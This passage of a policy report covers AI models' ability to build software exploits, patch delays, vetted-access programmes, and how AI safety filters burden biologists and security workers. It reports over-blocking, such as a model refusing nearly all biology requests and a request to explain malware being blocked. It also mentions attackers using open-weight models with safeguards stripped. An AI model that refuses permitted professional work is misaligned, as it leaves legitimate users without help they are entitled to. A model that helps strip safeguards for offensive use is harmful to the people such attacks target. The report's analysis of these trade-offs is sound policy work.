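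By autumn, open-weight models had caught up on some of this work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, with costs of roughly $1,000. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Working from published fixes is easier than finding a new flaw, and the same model failed to break into its target in Hacktron's PHP test. At the start of December, about two weeks into the forecast period, an attacker could therefore download a model with some of the capabilities Mythos Preview offered in April, but there was little evidence that they could get all of them this way.

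Much smaller models can do some of the earlier steps. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested twelve configurations of Qwen models that each fit on a single graphics card. Each configuration tried ten tasks three times, for 360 runs. The agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Crashing the program corresponds to the second of ExploitBench's five stages, so a success is still far from an exploit.

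The agents succeeded in 211 of 360 runs. They succeeded in 85% of runs on the six easier tasks, though two of those tasks accepted almost any input, and in 27 of 144 runs on the four harder ones. The models with 4 or 9 billion parameters never solved a harder task. Three successive generations of the 27-billion-parameter model each had 12 runs on the harder tasks and succeeded in 1, 4 and 4 of them. A compressed copy of the newest generation succeeded in 8, partly because it ran faster and the time limit had cut off many of the original's attempts.

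Almost every run that the researchers examined identified the right function, including those that failed. The failures usually came from the input file. One agent submitted 243 different files with the same formatting mistake, so its attempts were far from independent. That run might have succeeded with a scaffold that checked the format. Ten tasks and one family of models are too few to show how fast small models are improving.

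The length of the head start matters because repairs are slow. According to the averages in Mosk's study, Glasswing's members typically took about 110 days before the project to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and fixed only 28% within 90 days. A head start of four months, or about 120 days, would leave users about ten days to install a typical fix, even if the firm learned of the flaw on the first day. An eleven-month head start would leave them more than seven months. The Firefox result also suggests that users can have much less time to install a fix once it is published, because attackers can use it to work out the flaw.

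Companies can renew the head start by restricting each new model. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to vetted users at first, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and then did the same with GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI's researchers build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Each round can uncover flaws that the last model missed, but it also adds to the repair work and doesn't protect devices that nobody updates.

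### What the controls cost legitimate users

Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but that average doesn't show how severely they affected some users. Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. If, for example, 3% of sessions were about biology and the safeguards interrupted every one, the overall figure would still be below 5%, even though biologists could hardly use the model.

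In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and measured about 85% fewer biology requests passing to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork then mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. It defends the original filter by saying that it would otherwise have had to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months longer. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary restriction, although the restriction mainly burdened one profession.

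Security workers have had similar trouble. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that a request for Claude Code to explain how a piece of malware stole login credentials was blocked, with a link to the verification programme. Defense Access now covers malware analysis and is open to individuals. Anthropic aims to decide applications within two days, which is still a long wait for someone dealing with an infection, even if it is quick for a company's paperwork.

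Approval doesn't always give users much more access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a test in which the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version answered 2%. The requests included ways of gaining extra control over a system, which OpenAI may have meant to reserve for Daybreak Red. But Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers say these limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is strongest for work that GLM 5.3 can already do.

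Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover exploit-building. In Mosk's data, individuals with no listed employer found just over half of the 177,000 flaws published since January 2024, software makers' own teams found 4%, and more than a quarter had no known finder. Many of the flaws were in website plugins and other small web applications, so the figures overstate how much the most important software depends on individuals. Still, access rules that favour organisations over individuals exclude many of the people who have been finding flaws.

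### Who decides

The companies decide who gets access and can revoke it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The contract in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application page, allows the company to suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks its security or business requires it. Customers must also cover any claims that arise from misuse of their credentials, with no contractual limit. The power to restrict access lets a company act within minutes if an account starts attacking someone, but a hospital or bank can also lose a tool it relies on for defence because of a false alarm.

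The US government is increasingly involved in these decisions. It works with Anthropic on every application for Specialized Access and on the expansion of Glasswing, and in June it showed that it could take a model away from everyone. For the most dangerous uses, access is starting to resemble a government licence, though Anthropic still runs the programme. Supporters can point out that the government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic cannot check, and that the public has a stake in who tests the power grid. The arrangement is harder to justify to allies, whose firms depend on decisions in which their own governments have no say.

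British officials have already raised the worry that US technology companies are becoming more protectionist. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute the model to test before release, although similar American bodies had received it. Anthropic had not explained its decision, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before, so the evidence for a general trend was weak.

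The exclusion of Chinese firms is the hardest case. Mosk compares it to an export control because it makes a country's software security depend on access to another country's models. The harm extends beyond China, since attackers use flaws in Chinese-made routers and cameras to assemble large networks of infected devices. The owners of those devices and the targets of the resulting attacks may live anywhere. But Chinese law requires firms to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. If Chinese router makers had Mythos, they could repair more of their products, but officials would learn of many flaws before the repairs were ready. A tool that returned only patches would not avoid this, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes.
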